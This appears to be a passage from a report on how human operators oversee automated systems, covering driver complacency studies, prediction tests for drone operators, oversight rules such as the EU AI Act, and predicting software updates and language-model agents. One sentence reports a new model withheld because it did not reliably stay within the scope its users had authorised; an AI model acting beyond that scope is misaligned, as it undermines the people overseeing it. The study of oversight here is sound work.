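The results may conflict partly because the article's result on mental models covers only the users, while the thesis analysed everyone together. That difference doesn't obviously explain the result on trust. With so few drivers, choosing a different subgroup or measure can change the result, so the finding about mental models needs to be repeated with more drivers before anyone bases a course on it.

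Before the drive in the thesis experiment, users gave the statement that the system reacts to stationary objects an average rating of 2.15, on a scale where 1 was the right answer, and non-users gave it 3.38. The difference just missed statistical significance. Although the users knew no less than the non-users, they still came closer to the stopped car.

Bianchi Piccinini offers two explanations. Long use may have reduced the users' ability to react, much as operators lost skills when industrial plants were automated. Or users knew about the limitation but had probably never encountered it on the road, so they were slow to recognise it. Bolder drivers may also be the ones who buy these cars. Users came closer when driving manually too, although he had matched the groups on age, gender, driving experience and three questionnaires about driving and personality.

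If the second explanation is right, knowing a rule and noticing that it applies are different skills. An operator may know that the drone misses people under trees and still fail to check whether it is flying over trees.

### The automation conundrum

As an autonomous system takes on more of the work and does it more reliably, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less able to take over when they have to. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on how people oversee such systems.

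In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley traces the problem to three causes. People who trust a machine monitor it less. Automation changes the feedback they get, sometimes without the designers intending it. Watching a process is also more passive than running it. An operator who steers the drone by hand notices the wind while correcting for it, but when the drone steers itself, the wind is just another number on the screen, and the operator has little reason to look at it.

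The conundrum doesn't mean that reliability is bad for safety. Suppose a drone fails on 100 flights in 10,000 and its operators catch 80% of the failures, so 20 get through. A better drone fails on only 10 flights, but its operators have grown inattentive and catch 30%, so 7 get through. The better drone is still much safer. Each failure, however, is now far more likely to go uncaught, and an organisation that assumed the old catch rate would expect only 2. (All these numbers are invented, and the conundrum says nothing about how steeply awareness falls.)

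### Attention over several weeks

Researchers have tracked the decline most directly by putting cameras in cars. In *Rinse and repeat*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent each of 29 people a partially automated Volvo for four weeks. Analysts coded the video for activities that occupied the driver's hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

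IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes three groups of drivers studied over nearly three years. All three groups were more distracted with the automation on than when driving manually. In the first two groups, distraction with the automation on rose in the second fortnight. The third group was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time with the automation on.

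The third group differed from the earlier ones in three ways. Its cars had newer software, with better lane centring and more urgent warnings. Its members had to do a lot of highway driving to qualify. Their introduction to the car had stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas the earlier groups had heard about its limitations. Any of these differences could have made them careless sooner. The difference in training is the most interesting for an organisation writing a course, and it would be easy to test by changing only the introduction.

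In the companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. The car checked their attention with a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car showed a reminder, then escalated to alarms, and finally stopped and locked the driver out of the feature for the rest of the trip.

The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles with the automation on. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers nudged the wheel sooner after a reminder and took their hands off again sooner once it had gone. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things around the time of the reminders.

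By one measure, these drivers had become expert users, since they could predict when the car would warn them and what would stop the warning. About half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, which probably made drivers take them less seriously. Their understanding of the warning system improved as their attention to the road got worse, and they used it to look away with fewer warnings, and perhaps more safely.

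*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a longer study with more reassuring results, tested drivers on the highway before and after six to eight weeks of commuting with partial automation. At first, behavioural measures suggested that drivers paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving manually. By the second test, attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler stretch of highway. Recordings of brain activity showed no sign of lower attention under automation.

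On their commutes, drivers triggered more warnings as they gained experience, which Strayer and colleagues interpreted as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. Drivers also did more side tasks over time, but the increase wasn't specific to the automation, so some of it may come from getting used to the car. They said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander but kept monitoring in case they had to take over.

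Strayer and colleagues think that drivers stayed engaged on the whole, while the IIHS wants stronger safeguards against misuse. But both studies found that drivers lost some attention as they became familiar with the systems, and neither measured how often a driver would have missed something important. The Volvos dated from 2017 and the Tesla from 2020. In a newer car that monitors the driver's eyes, nudging the wheel would be less effective at passing the attention checks.

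### Why ordinary use teaches so little about limits

The Tesla drivers got a reminder about every three miles, and could see from each one immediately whether their understanding of the system was right. With that much feedback, they learned the timing of the reminders within weeks. Drivers get far less practice with the limitations that matter most for safety.

Most flights, like the ordinary mornings in the route example, fit many different rules. Over open ground, "the drone finds people anywhere" and "the drone misses people under trees" both predict a 97% success rate, so a thousand searches there should leave an undecided operator still undecided. In practice, a thousand successes feel like proof, whichever belief the operator started with. This may be how Carney's twelve confident drivers became so sure of answers that were no better than in week 1.

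The table shows the chance that an operator has never met a particular edge case, if each flight is equally likely to include it.

| Flights so far | Edge case on 1 flight in 50 | Edge case on 1 flight in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 14% |

Luck alone will therefore leave equally experienced operators with very different knowledge. After 50 flights, about two in three have met the more common edge case, and the rest know nothing about it despite having flown the same hours. Similar luck may have separated Carney's groups, two of which started with almost the same score and finished 36 points apart. Carney and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they had little insight into what made people's mental models change, but they cite focus groups in which owners said that experimenting with the system and encountering real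 edge cases had helped them most. That fits the higher scores of Pradhan's drivers who met rare edge cases in the simulator.

Real exposure is often narrower than assumed in the table, because careful people avoid difficult situations. Drivers in Strayer's study were less likely to use the automation when driving was demanding, and the experienced users in Bianchi Piccinini's road test used theirs almost entirely on motorways in light traffic. This caution was sensible, but it also removed the situations most likely to correct a mistaken belief, and no critical situation came up during the road test.

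An operator who recalls the drone whenever it nears trees never finds out whether it would have avoided them, so an overcautious belief can last as long as an overconfident one. Operators shouldn't test this while searching for a real victim, so they need to do it in a simulator or a practice search with a dummy.

### How far this applies to trained crews

Drivers are a convenient but rough substitute for soldiers and plant operators. They usually get little or no training, nobody debriefs them, and they can look at their phones without a supervisor noticing. Figures such as five drives or a 64% fall in escalations come from particular cars and roads, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers in a control room.

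No operator, however disciplined, can learn from events that don't happen to them. This sampling problem can be worse in military work. A Patriot crew, for example, could have served for years without seeing the software mislabel an aircraft.

The case is less clear for attention. The review of complacency discussed earlier found it in experts as well as beginners, and Endsley's conundrum applies to aviation, cyber operations and robotics as well as cars, so crews are unlikely to be immune. Unlike commuters, crews may have a second person on watch and procedures that force regular checks. But someone supervising a drone from a trailer may be several hours into a dull shift and, unlike a driver, is in no physical danger if they stop watching. A month of video from a real operations room would be more useful evidence on this than another month-long study in a Volvo.

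Crews can share experience, which is a large advantage. Suppose 100 operators make 50 flights each, and an edge case turns up on one flight in 500. It will occur about ten times, and about 90 of the operators will never have seen it. Ten logged examples are enough for a briefing or a simulator session, so the organisation could teach every operator what only a few have learned by chance. But operators have to report those flights first, and one who recalled the drone in time and lost nothing may not think there is anything to report.

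## Testing whether operators can predict the machine

Hours of use, confidence and trust are poor guides to what an operator knows, so an organisation has to ask operators for predictions and check them. In a prediction test, which researchers call forward simulation, a person sees a situation, says what the machine will do, and scores a point if the prediction is correct. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the person sees what the machine did in one situation and predicts what it would do after a stated change, such as a battery charge ten percentage points lower.

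### Building the test

To test operators on the search drone, an examiner might give them the detector reading, hovering time, battery level and terrain, then ask whether the drone will keep hovering, report a victim, move on or go home within the next minute.

Half the situations should be familiar ones that closely copy the training runs. The other half should differ from training in something that affects the drone's choice, so a different field with the same readings doesn't count. For example, the drone reports a victim when the detector reaches 80%, and it goes home when the battery falls to 25%, whatever it is doing. A situation where both happen at once is new if the course never showed those two rules in conflict, but a trainee who learned both can still work out what the drone will do.

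The correct answers have to come from the drone's actual behavior, because the manual only describes what the drone is supposed to do. The tester runs each situation in the simulator, or takes it from a flight log, and records the drone's choice. If the drone doesn't always choose the same way, each situation needs several runs. If it goes home in seven runs out of ten, for example, even the best prediction is wrong 30% of the time, so the tester should either drop the question or ask how likely the drone is to go home.

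Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out four rules for tests of this kind:

- Test people on different cases from the ones that the explanations covered, so that the explanations don't give away the answers.
- Measure how well people predict after seeing examples without explanations, and compare.
- Include as many cases where the machine was wrong as cases where it was right.
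- Make people answer every question, so that nobody can raise their score by skipping the hard ones.

The third rule, that the machine should be wrong in about half the test cases, is the easiest to overlook. If a drone is right 90% of the time about whether there is a victim below, an operator who judges the camera picture correctly and assumes that the drone agrees will predict its verdict 90% of the time while knowing nothing about the drone. If the drone was wrong in half the test cases, the same method scores 50%. But a balanced test contains far more machine errors than a normal week does, so the score doesn't measure how often the operator will be right in service.

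A language model may be a poor substitute for people in these tests, even when volunteers are scarce. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two on yes/no questions and found that the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Explanations also improved the language model's predictions much more than people's, so using it in place of volunteers would have made the explanations look more helpful to people than they were.

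### Asking for the reason as well

Operators should give their reasons in the test too, as they did in the practice runs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 200 people's predictions with their reasons. Participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the line, marked with a coloured highlight, contained a peak or a dip. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

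The highlight was in exactly the right place for 51 of the participants. Of these, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, but only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong rule, and the other two said they had found no pattern or mentioned only the highlight.

Luck doesn't explain the other eleven. Somebody tossing a coin gets 16 or more out of 20 about once in 170 attempts, so 51 people guessing would be expected to produce less than one such score. The eleven may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, or written too little for the researchers to recognise it. The difference would probably not matter to Ryseff, who wants to train soldiers' instincts. But it should matter to an organisation, because a trainee with a wrong reason may make a wrong prediction in the next unfamiliar situation. If a trainee expects the drone to leave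 "because it hasn't found anybody", the tester can check that reason with a drone that has found nobody, has a full battery and has only just started to hover.

Knowing the rule didn't guarantee good predictions either. In a second group, the highlight was slightly misplaced and covered 85% of the right stretch. Seventeen people in that group described the rule correctly, but nine of them got fewer than 16 labels right. They were probably applying the rule to partly wrong information, as operators with a faulty sensor also have to do.

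Written reasons take more work to mark. Two of the researchers sorted all 200 answers separately, agreed on 173 and settled the rest by discussion. Keeping separate marks for the reason and the action is sensible, since adding them together would hide mismatches between the two.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose the test has 20 familiar and 20 new situations, and in each half the drone keeps hovering 12 times. Anyone who writes "keep hovering" for every question scores 60%. The correction for this is

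skill = (share correct − share correct by guessing) ÷ (1 − share correct by guessing).

A skill of 1 is a perfect score, 0 is no better than always predicting the most common action, and a negative score is worse than that. Two operators take the test.

| | Familiar, out of 20 | New, out of 20 | Total, out of 40 | Skill on familiar | Skill on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 19 | 11 | 30 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
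| Second operator | 16 | 16 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the first operator's new cases, for example, the sum is (0.55 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40 = −0.125.

Their totals are almost the same, but the first operator has memorised the training runs. On new situations, that operator would have scored higher by answering "keep hovering" all twenty times. An instructor who tested only familiar situations would have missed this and preferred the first operator. The second operator does equally well on both halves, as we would expect from someone who applies the drone's rules but sometimes makes mistakes.

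Twenty questions is not many, though. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from roughly 58% to 92% (95% Wilson interval), which just includes the guessing rate of 60%. The second operator probably has some skill, but may have guessed and been lucky.

The first operator's 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of 34% to 74%, which overlaps with the second operator's range, so it isn't certain that the second is better on new situations. The first operator's drop from 19 out of 20 is more convincing, because the range for that score, 76% to 99%, lies just above the range for the new cases. The tester can be fairly sure that this person's knowledge doesn't carry over, as long as the new questions weren't harder. The second operator's steady score suggests that they weren't, and a few people who never took the course could answer both halves as a further check.

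More questions narrow the range. If the second operator got 64 of 80 new situations right, still 80%, the range would be 70% to 87%, and guessing would no longer be a plausible explanation. At a minute per question, the test would take an hour and twenty minutes. An organisation that wants to judge the course rather than the individual can pool the answers of many trainees, but it should give them different situations. If twenty people answer the same twenty questions, their answers provide very little evidence about how well trainees would predict the machine in other situations.

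### Feeling that one understands

Asking operators whether they understand the machine is a poor way to find out whether they can predict it, though it would take much less work than these tests.

In Hase and Bansal's study, 32 students predicted the output of software that classified film reviews or estimated whether somebody earned more than $50,000. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the software had reached its answer. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Any relationship was too weak to find in several hundred answers, though the researchers point out that this doesn't prove there was none.

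Hong and Roth found a similar gap with a language model. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. When they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth count this as a modest gain, but it is small enough to be chance, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Even if the accuracy gain is real, the rise in confidence is hard to justify.

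Some volunteers' written reasons show how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer had correctly guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question about police officers. But because the explanation of the first answer compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the volunteer decided that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and switched to a wrong prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question, which is a good reason for training material to state criteria instead of using persuasive prose.

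*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) is the largest and most complicated of the studies here that include direct questions about predictability. Its 200 participants learned to predict a program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive by adding up a score for each word. The program was bad at negation, so it judged "Wasn't good..." to be positive. Participants saw 20 examples, predicted the program's verdict on new sentences, and rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

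The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and actually predicting it was 0.05, which is practically zero. Adding random noise to the program made people predict it less well, but they felt it was just as predictable. Showing the same information as coloured text instead of a bar chart made the program feel more predictable, but people predicted it no better.

However, in a statistical model that accounted for trust, time spent and the version of the program, people who felt that the program was more predictable did predict it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. Trust and felt predictability usually rise together, so their opposite relationships with accuracy may cancel out in the simple correlation. The feeling of predictability therefore has some value, but an instructor can't easily separate the useful part of one trainee's rating from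 the misleading part.

Baer's participants had the least reliable sense of understanding when their information was poor, and they had no way to tell that it was. When the highlight was in exactly the right place, ratings such as "I understand how the AI works" had weak to moderate correlations with correct predictions (0.28 to 0.43). When highlights were misplaced, most of the correlations fell to about zero. In the group whose highlights covered only 70% of the right stretch, 40% of people still said they understood the AI, although the group averaged 54% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

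### What other measures miss

Organisations already use several other useful measures, but an operator can do well on any of them without being able to predict the machine.

| Measure | With the search drone | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-model questionnaire | "The drone goes home at 25% battery. True or false?" | The operator knows each rule but not what happens when two conflict |
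| Situation-awareness probe | The screen goes blank: "What was the battery level?" | The operator read the figure but doesn't know what the drone will do at that level |
| Agreement | Operator and drone each judge whether a field is safe to cross | They agreed by luck, or for different reasons |
| Trust scale | "I can rely on the drone," from 1 to 7 | The operator trusts it in the wrong conditions |
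| Reliance compared with reliability | How often the operator accepts the drone's result, and how often it is right | The operator double-checks the wrong flights |

Questionnaires are quick, and the true/false ones in the AAA Foundation's driving studies detected differences between drivers, but someone guessing would get half of the questions right on average. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cuts the guessing rate to 20% by using questions with five options in an experiment with software that forecasts demand for bicycles. The answers depend on how the software uses its inputs, so common sense about bicycles isn't enough. Participants also have to identify the conditions in which the software performs badly.

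Even a good questionnaire can give a different result from a prediction test. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two ways of explaining what would have changed a machine's decision. For the drone, one would be "at 24% battery it would have gone home" and the other "at any level up to 25% it would have gone home". Explanations that gave a range significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation. But when people had to mimic the AI's behaviour, no type of explanation did significantly better than another. A range looks like the better way to state a rule, though the experiment doesn't show that it makes people better at applying one.

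In a situation-awareness probe, the assessor usually freezes a simulation, hides the screen and asks the operator what was happening. Of these measures, probes are the best at detecting when an operator has stopped paying attention. A written prediction test can't detect this because it gives the operator all the facts. Some probes include questions about what will happen next, which test prediction unless the screen was showing a forecast just before the freeze.

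In the Mars landing experiment, Srivastava and colleagues used agreement with the software as a "crude measure" of shared awareness. Because the software was always right, people who agreed with it may just have been good at the task.

Some agreement also happens by chance. If an operator and a drone independently call 80% of fields safe, they will agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An operator who understands the drone well should sometimes disagree with it. For example, an operator who sees a person under a tree and knows that the drone will fly off without reporting them disagrees with the drone but predicts it correctly. Agreement between two operators has a similar weakness, because both may have learned the same wrong rule from the same instructor.

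A trust scale gives one number, though operators may trust some of a machine's functions more than others. Robert Hoffman, a researcher on a 2019 National Academies panel, objected to the idea that trust settles at a correct point on a scale. He described it as a changing mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in the different things a machine does. That fits Bahner's students, who learned to doubt the alarm but still believed the diagnoses. Asking about each function separately would help, but it would still measure operators' attitudes rather than their ability to predict the machine.

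Comparing reliance with reliability is closer to what an organisation cares about, since it measures what operators do. But the averages can match even when operators rely on the machine when it is wrong. Suppose the drone is right on 90 flights out of 100, and the operator accepts its result on 90 and double-checks the other ten. The operator would appear perfectly calibrated even if they had double-checked ten correct results and accepted all ten wrong ones.

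The machine's average accuracy can also mislead. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a machine with 90% accuracy that fails every time in poor visibility. An operator who relies on it nine times out of ten in all weathers matches the average but relies on it far too often in fog. Comparing reliance with accuracy therefore requires separate figures for each condition, and for right and wrong results. Separating right from wrong results matters because explanations can increase reliance on both. In a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), people who saw explanations accepted the AI's decisions more often even when those decisions were wrong.

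Good reliance doesn't require much understanding, either, since an operator can achieve it by following an error rule.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that a person can misread a machine's explanation and still predict its behaviour correctly. The misreading will presumably lead to a wrong prediction later, in a case where it matters. A bigger problem is that operators taking a prediction test know there is something to predict. On a real shift, they have to notice for themselves that the drone is about to do something odd. Bianchi Piccinini suspected that his experienced drivers knew about stationary cars but were slow to realise that they were looking at one. Some of the questions should therefore come up during a busy simulator run, under the job's time limit. An operator who does well on paper but badly in the simulator needs more practice rather than another lecture on the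 rules.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules on military AI or human oversight sets a test of understanding that an operator could fail. They all require people to understand the machine, but each specifies the level of understanding only with an adverb.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, was issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires "readily understandable" interfaces and training that lets operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions. The department must review that training periodically. The directive also requires rigorous testing of the weapon, but it sets no measure of whether the training worked, so a commander could comply by providing a good course even if nobody remembered it.

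The UK's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, lists understanding as one of five ethical principles. The system and its outputs must be "appropriately understood" by the relevant people, and designers must build in ways for them to gain that understanding. Project teams must decide what counts as appropriate and justify their decision. The directive sets no pass mark and doesn't require a test of whether people can predict what the system will do.

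The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, isn't legally binding. States that endorse it agree that they should train the people who use or approve military AI to "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make sound judgements in context and resist automation bias. A prediction test has a similar purpose, but the declaration gives no way of measuring that understanding.

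Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, one of three relevant articles, covers AI literacy, and the EU has weakened it. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. It didn't specify what level was sufficient, but it implied that there was one. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, instead requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), they don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

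Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand" the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret their output, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a measurable test of understanding. The closest is Article 14's requirement that at least two people confirm certain biometric identifications, which specifies how many people are needed but not how well they must understand the system. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

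Many of the machines that operators most need to predict fall outside these two articles anyway. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also applies only a short list of provisions to high-risk AI in certain products that have their own safety laws, including cars and aircraft, and Articles 14 and 26 aren't on the list. (A reader looking for duties on operators should also know that the Act uses "operator" for companies such as suppliers and importers. The person at the controls is somebody to whom a company has assigned human oversight.)

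There are decent reasons not to write a pass mark into law. A score of 80% is respectable if guessing would get 60%, but terrible if guessing would get 95%. An organisation that set its own test could also pass everyone by choosing easy questions. Brookings adds that there is no agreement on how much testing a human-machine team needs, or what kind.

A rule could avoid most of this by specifying the test procedure but not a passing score. It would require someone other than the instructor to choose the situations, including new ones, and to take the correct answers from the machine's recorded behaviour. The organisation would have to report the guessing rate and the range of uncertainty beside each result. Regulators and commanders could still disagree about whether a skill of 0.5 on new situations is enough for a particular machine, but they would have evidence that an attendance sheet can't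 provide.

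## Systems that are updated, and language-model agents

An operator who passes a prediction test can predict the version of the machine tested. If its maker then installs new software, the operator goes on predicting the old version's behavior. An update can therefore improve the machine and still make a trained operator worse at supervising it.

### A better machine and a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a way to measure the problem. An update is compatible with what users already know if the new version still gets right the cases that the old one got right. The score is

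compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

Suppose the old version of the drone's victim detector is right on 80 of 100 searches and the new version is right on 90, but the new version is wrong on 8 of the 80 that the old one got right. It still gets the other 72 right, so compatibility is 72/80 = 0.90. Operators will wrongly trust the new version in those 8 cases.

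The table compares a newcomer who accepts every result with a trained operator who knows which 20 searches the old version gets wrong and sends people on foot to check them.

| Wrong results accepted in 100 searches | Old version | New version, same habits |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 20 | 10 |
| Trained operator | 0 | 8 |

The update halves the newcomer's mistakes but raises the trained operator's from zero to eight. The trained operator also sends people out 18 times to check results that are now correct. After relearning where the machine fails, the same operator could get back to zero mistakes with only ten checks.

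A compatibility of 0.90 is no higher than the new version's accuracy across all searches, which is also 90%. Knowing that the old version could handle a search therefore doesn't help the operator predict whether the new one can, and the trained operator now does no better than someone who checks 20 searches at random. An organisation should compare the compatibility score with the new version's accuracy, because if the score is no higher, the operators' knowledge of the old failures is no longer useful.

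In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people repeatedly decided whether to accept a simulated adviser's recommendation, which let them learn where it made mistakes. A more accurate adviser then replaced it, but when the new one made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, person and adviser together did worse. This was a simple game, and operators in the field may take longer to adjust, since they often don't find out when a drone has missed somebody.

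Bansal and colleagues also found this problem outside games. When they retrained software on data from three high-stakes classification tasks, current methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed an extra penalty during retraining for each mistake that the old version didn't make.

Suppose every mistake carries a penalty of 1 point and a new mistake adds 2 more. The version described above makes 10 mistakes, 8 of them new, for a total penalty of 10 + 16 = 26. Another candidate makes 13 mistakes, only 2 of them new, for a total of 13 + 4 = 17. Retraining would select the second, which is less accurate (87%) but more compatible (0.975). Operators who keep their old habits would accept 2 wrong results instead of 8.

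That is a good trade if operators can't retrain soon. If they can, the more accurate version is better, because operators who have learned when it fails need to check 10 searches instead of 13.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, because this could improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. The gains varied widely between users. Personalization suits an adviser that serves one person, but it would work badly for a shared drone, because operators could no longer warn each other about failures if each had a slightly different machine.

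Compatibility also measures only whether the machine is right, but an operator has to predict its correct actions as well as its mistakes. Suppose an update makes the drone go home at 30% battery instead of 25%. Neither threshold is a mistake, so the compatibility score doesn't change, but every operator will expect the drone to stay out longer than it does.

### What to announce, reteach and retest

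To find such changes, testers can run the old and new versions through the same situations before anyone installs the update. These situations should include the practice runs from the course, the questions from the prediction test and the known edge cases.

| Finding | Announce | Reteach | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in any situation tried | That there is a new version, and what the testers compared | Nothing | A few questions |
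| A different action | The old and new behaviour side by side | The new rule, with practice runs on both sides of the change | Questions on which the two versions differ |
| A new failure where the old version coped | The conditions and the failure rate | A practice run in which the machine fails this way | A busy simulator run that includes the failure |
| Nobody can compare the versions | That past experience may no longer apply | The whole course, as for a new machine | The whole test |

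A single sentence could be enough to announce the battery change, but operators will still predict the old behavior out of habit. If the battery is at 41% at 14:04, an operator who has flown the drone for a year will say that it heads home at 14:20, but the updated version heads home at 14:15. A practice run at 28% would expose the habit, because the old version would keep searching at that level and the new one goes home.

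One earlier practice run started at 28% battery, and the right answer at the time was that the drone would finish its hover. An instructor who keeps the old answer sheet would now mark the correct prediction wrong. Testers therefore need to rerun every stored question on the new version, and someone has to change the display from "Battery 41/25" to "Battery 41/30".

Suppliers' release notes are a poor substitute for the comparison. A supplier may correctly report that a new version "finds more victims in woodland" but omit that it has started to miss people on snow. The announcement should list new failures first because they put people at risk. Improvements can come a little later, because an operator who hasn't heard about one only checks more than necessary.

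Operators who haven't passed the retest should stay on the old version or work with someone who has passed. This gives the organisation a reason to combine small updates, so that crews relearn the machine twice a year instead of every fortnight. Urgent security fixes can't wait for a combined update.

Operators with long experience need the retest more. In Guo and Yang's counting model, one failure after 100 successes barely lowers trust, but it should lower trust much more if all those successes came from the old version. The retraining rule is only a proposal, and it needs a trial in which one group of crews gets just the announcement and another also gets the practice and retest.

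### Predicting a language model

A language-model agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with tools such as email or a payment system. Suppose one orders spare parts for the drones. As with any language model, its written instructions don't settle every case, and its choices may change with the wording of a request. Its operator therefore has no rule like the 25% battery rule to learn.

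Updates also make systems harder to predict. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a new model that was better at completing complex tasks but did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An operator who had learned when an earlier model stops to ask permission could easily have been wrong about when the new one would.

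People try to predict language models, mostly by generalising from answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. A wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one.

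The generalisations were often reasonable but wrong about the model. One model worked out which position a footballer ended up in after several swaps, so people expected it to answer an almost identical question correctly, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues explain how such surprises can make a more capable model less useful. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users soon learn the first model's limits, so they give it only arithmetic and always get right answers. They assume that the second can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus questions, a third of its answers are wrong.

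The researchers then used software trained on the survey to estimate people's expectations, and compared these with what eight real models got right. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, to represent users who would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379.

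The best score in that high-stakes comparison was only 0.392, so it gives little evidence that larger models are worse. But it does show that people's expectations fitted GPT-4 no better than much weaker models when mistakes had serious consequences. The survey didn't name a model, and participants saw only one answer before generalising. Someone who has worked with an agent for months might predict it better. All eight models are also now old.

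More recent evidence suggests that capable models are at least more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a statistical model could predict a language model's decisions from the probabilities it gives, and those probabilities from its decisions. For example, a language model instructed to cancel a flight if the chance of rain is above 60% should cancel when it puts that chance at 70%. The researchers also fitted the statistical model to decisions presented in two ways and tested it on decisions presented in a third, then did the same with subject areas. For less capable language models, these predictions were significantly less accurate than predictions in a familiar setting. More capable ones behaved more coherently, so an observer needed less information about each new setting.

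This doesn't contradict the finding about GPT-4, because a model can be consistent in ways that people don't expect. Testers can hope that what they measure in one setting will hold in another. But the observer here was a statistical model with a lot of data, and the decisions had stated thresholds or betting odds, which a parts-ordering agent's decisions lack.

### Whether the model's explanations help

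Operators can ask a language model why it took an action. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used the counterfactual simulation described in the previous section to test whether such explanations let people predict the model's next answers. At the time, people usually judged explanations by whether they sounded sensible.

If a language model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation is a good guide to the model even though it is false. An explanation can also be factually sound and lead readers to predict the wrong answer. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

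People who used a model's explanation to infer its answers to yes/no follow-up questions were right about 80% of the time. That figure excludes questions the explanation didn't settle, which made up more than 40% of the follow-up questions written by language models. The people judging agreed only moderately on what an explanation implied. How plausible an explanation sounded had no correlation with how well it predicted the model, so operators can't identify useful explanations by how convincing they are.

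People's predictions also depend heavily on how much the situation changes. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations made the 28 volunteers much more confident but only slightly more accurate. Hong and Roth broke the results down by how the follow-up question differed from the first.

| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "all" becomes "some" | 82% | 84% |
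| Extra facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| An assumption overturned | 36% | 40% |

Each row is based on 100 questions, so these gains could all be due to chance. The drop in the last row is far larger. Many volunteers assumed that the model would answer as it had before, which works when the question has barely changed. When the question overturned an assumption, they did worse than a coin toss, and the explanation often didn't mention the condition that had changed. Operators would probably have the same trouble with edge cases, which also overturn assumptions.

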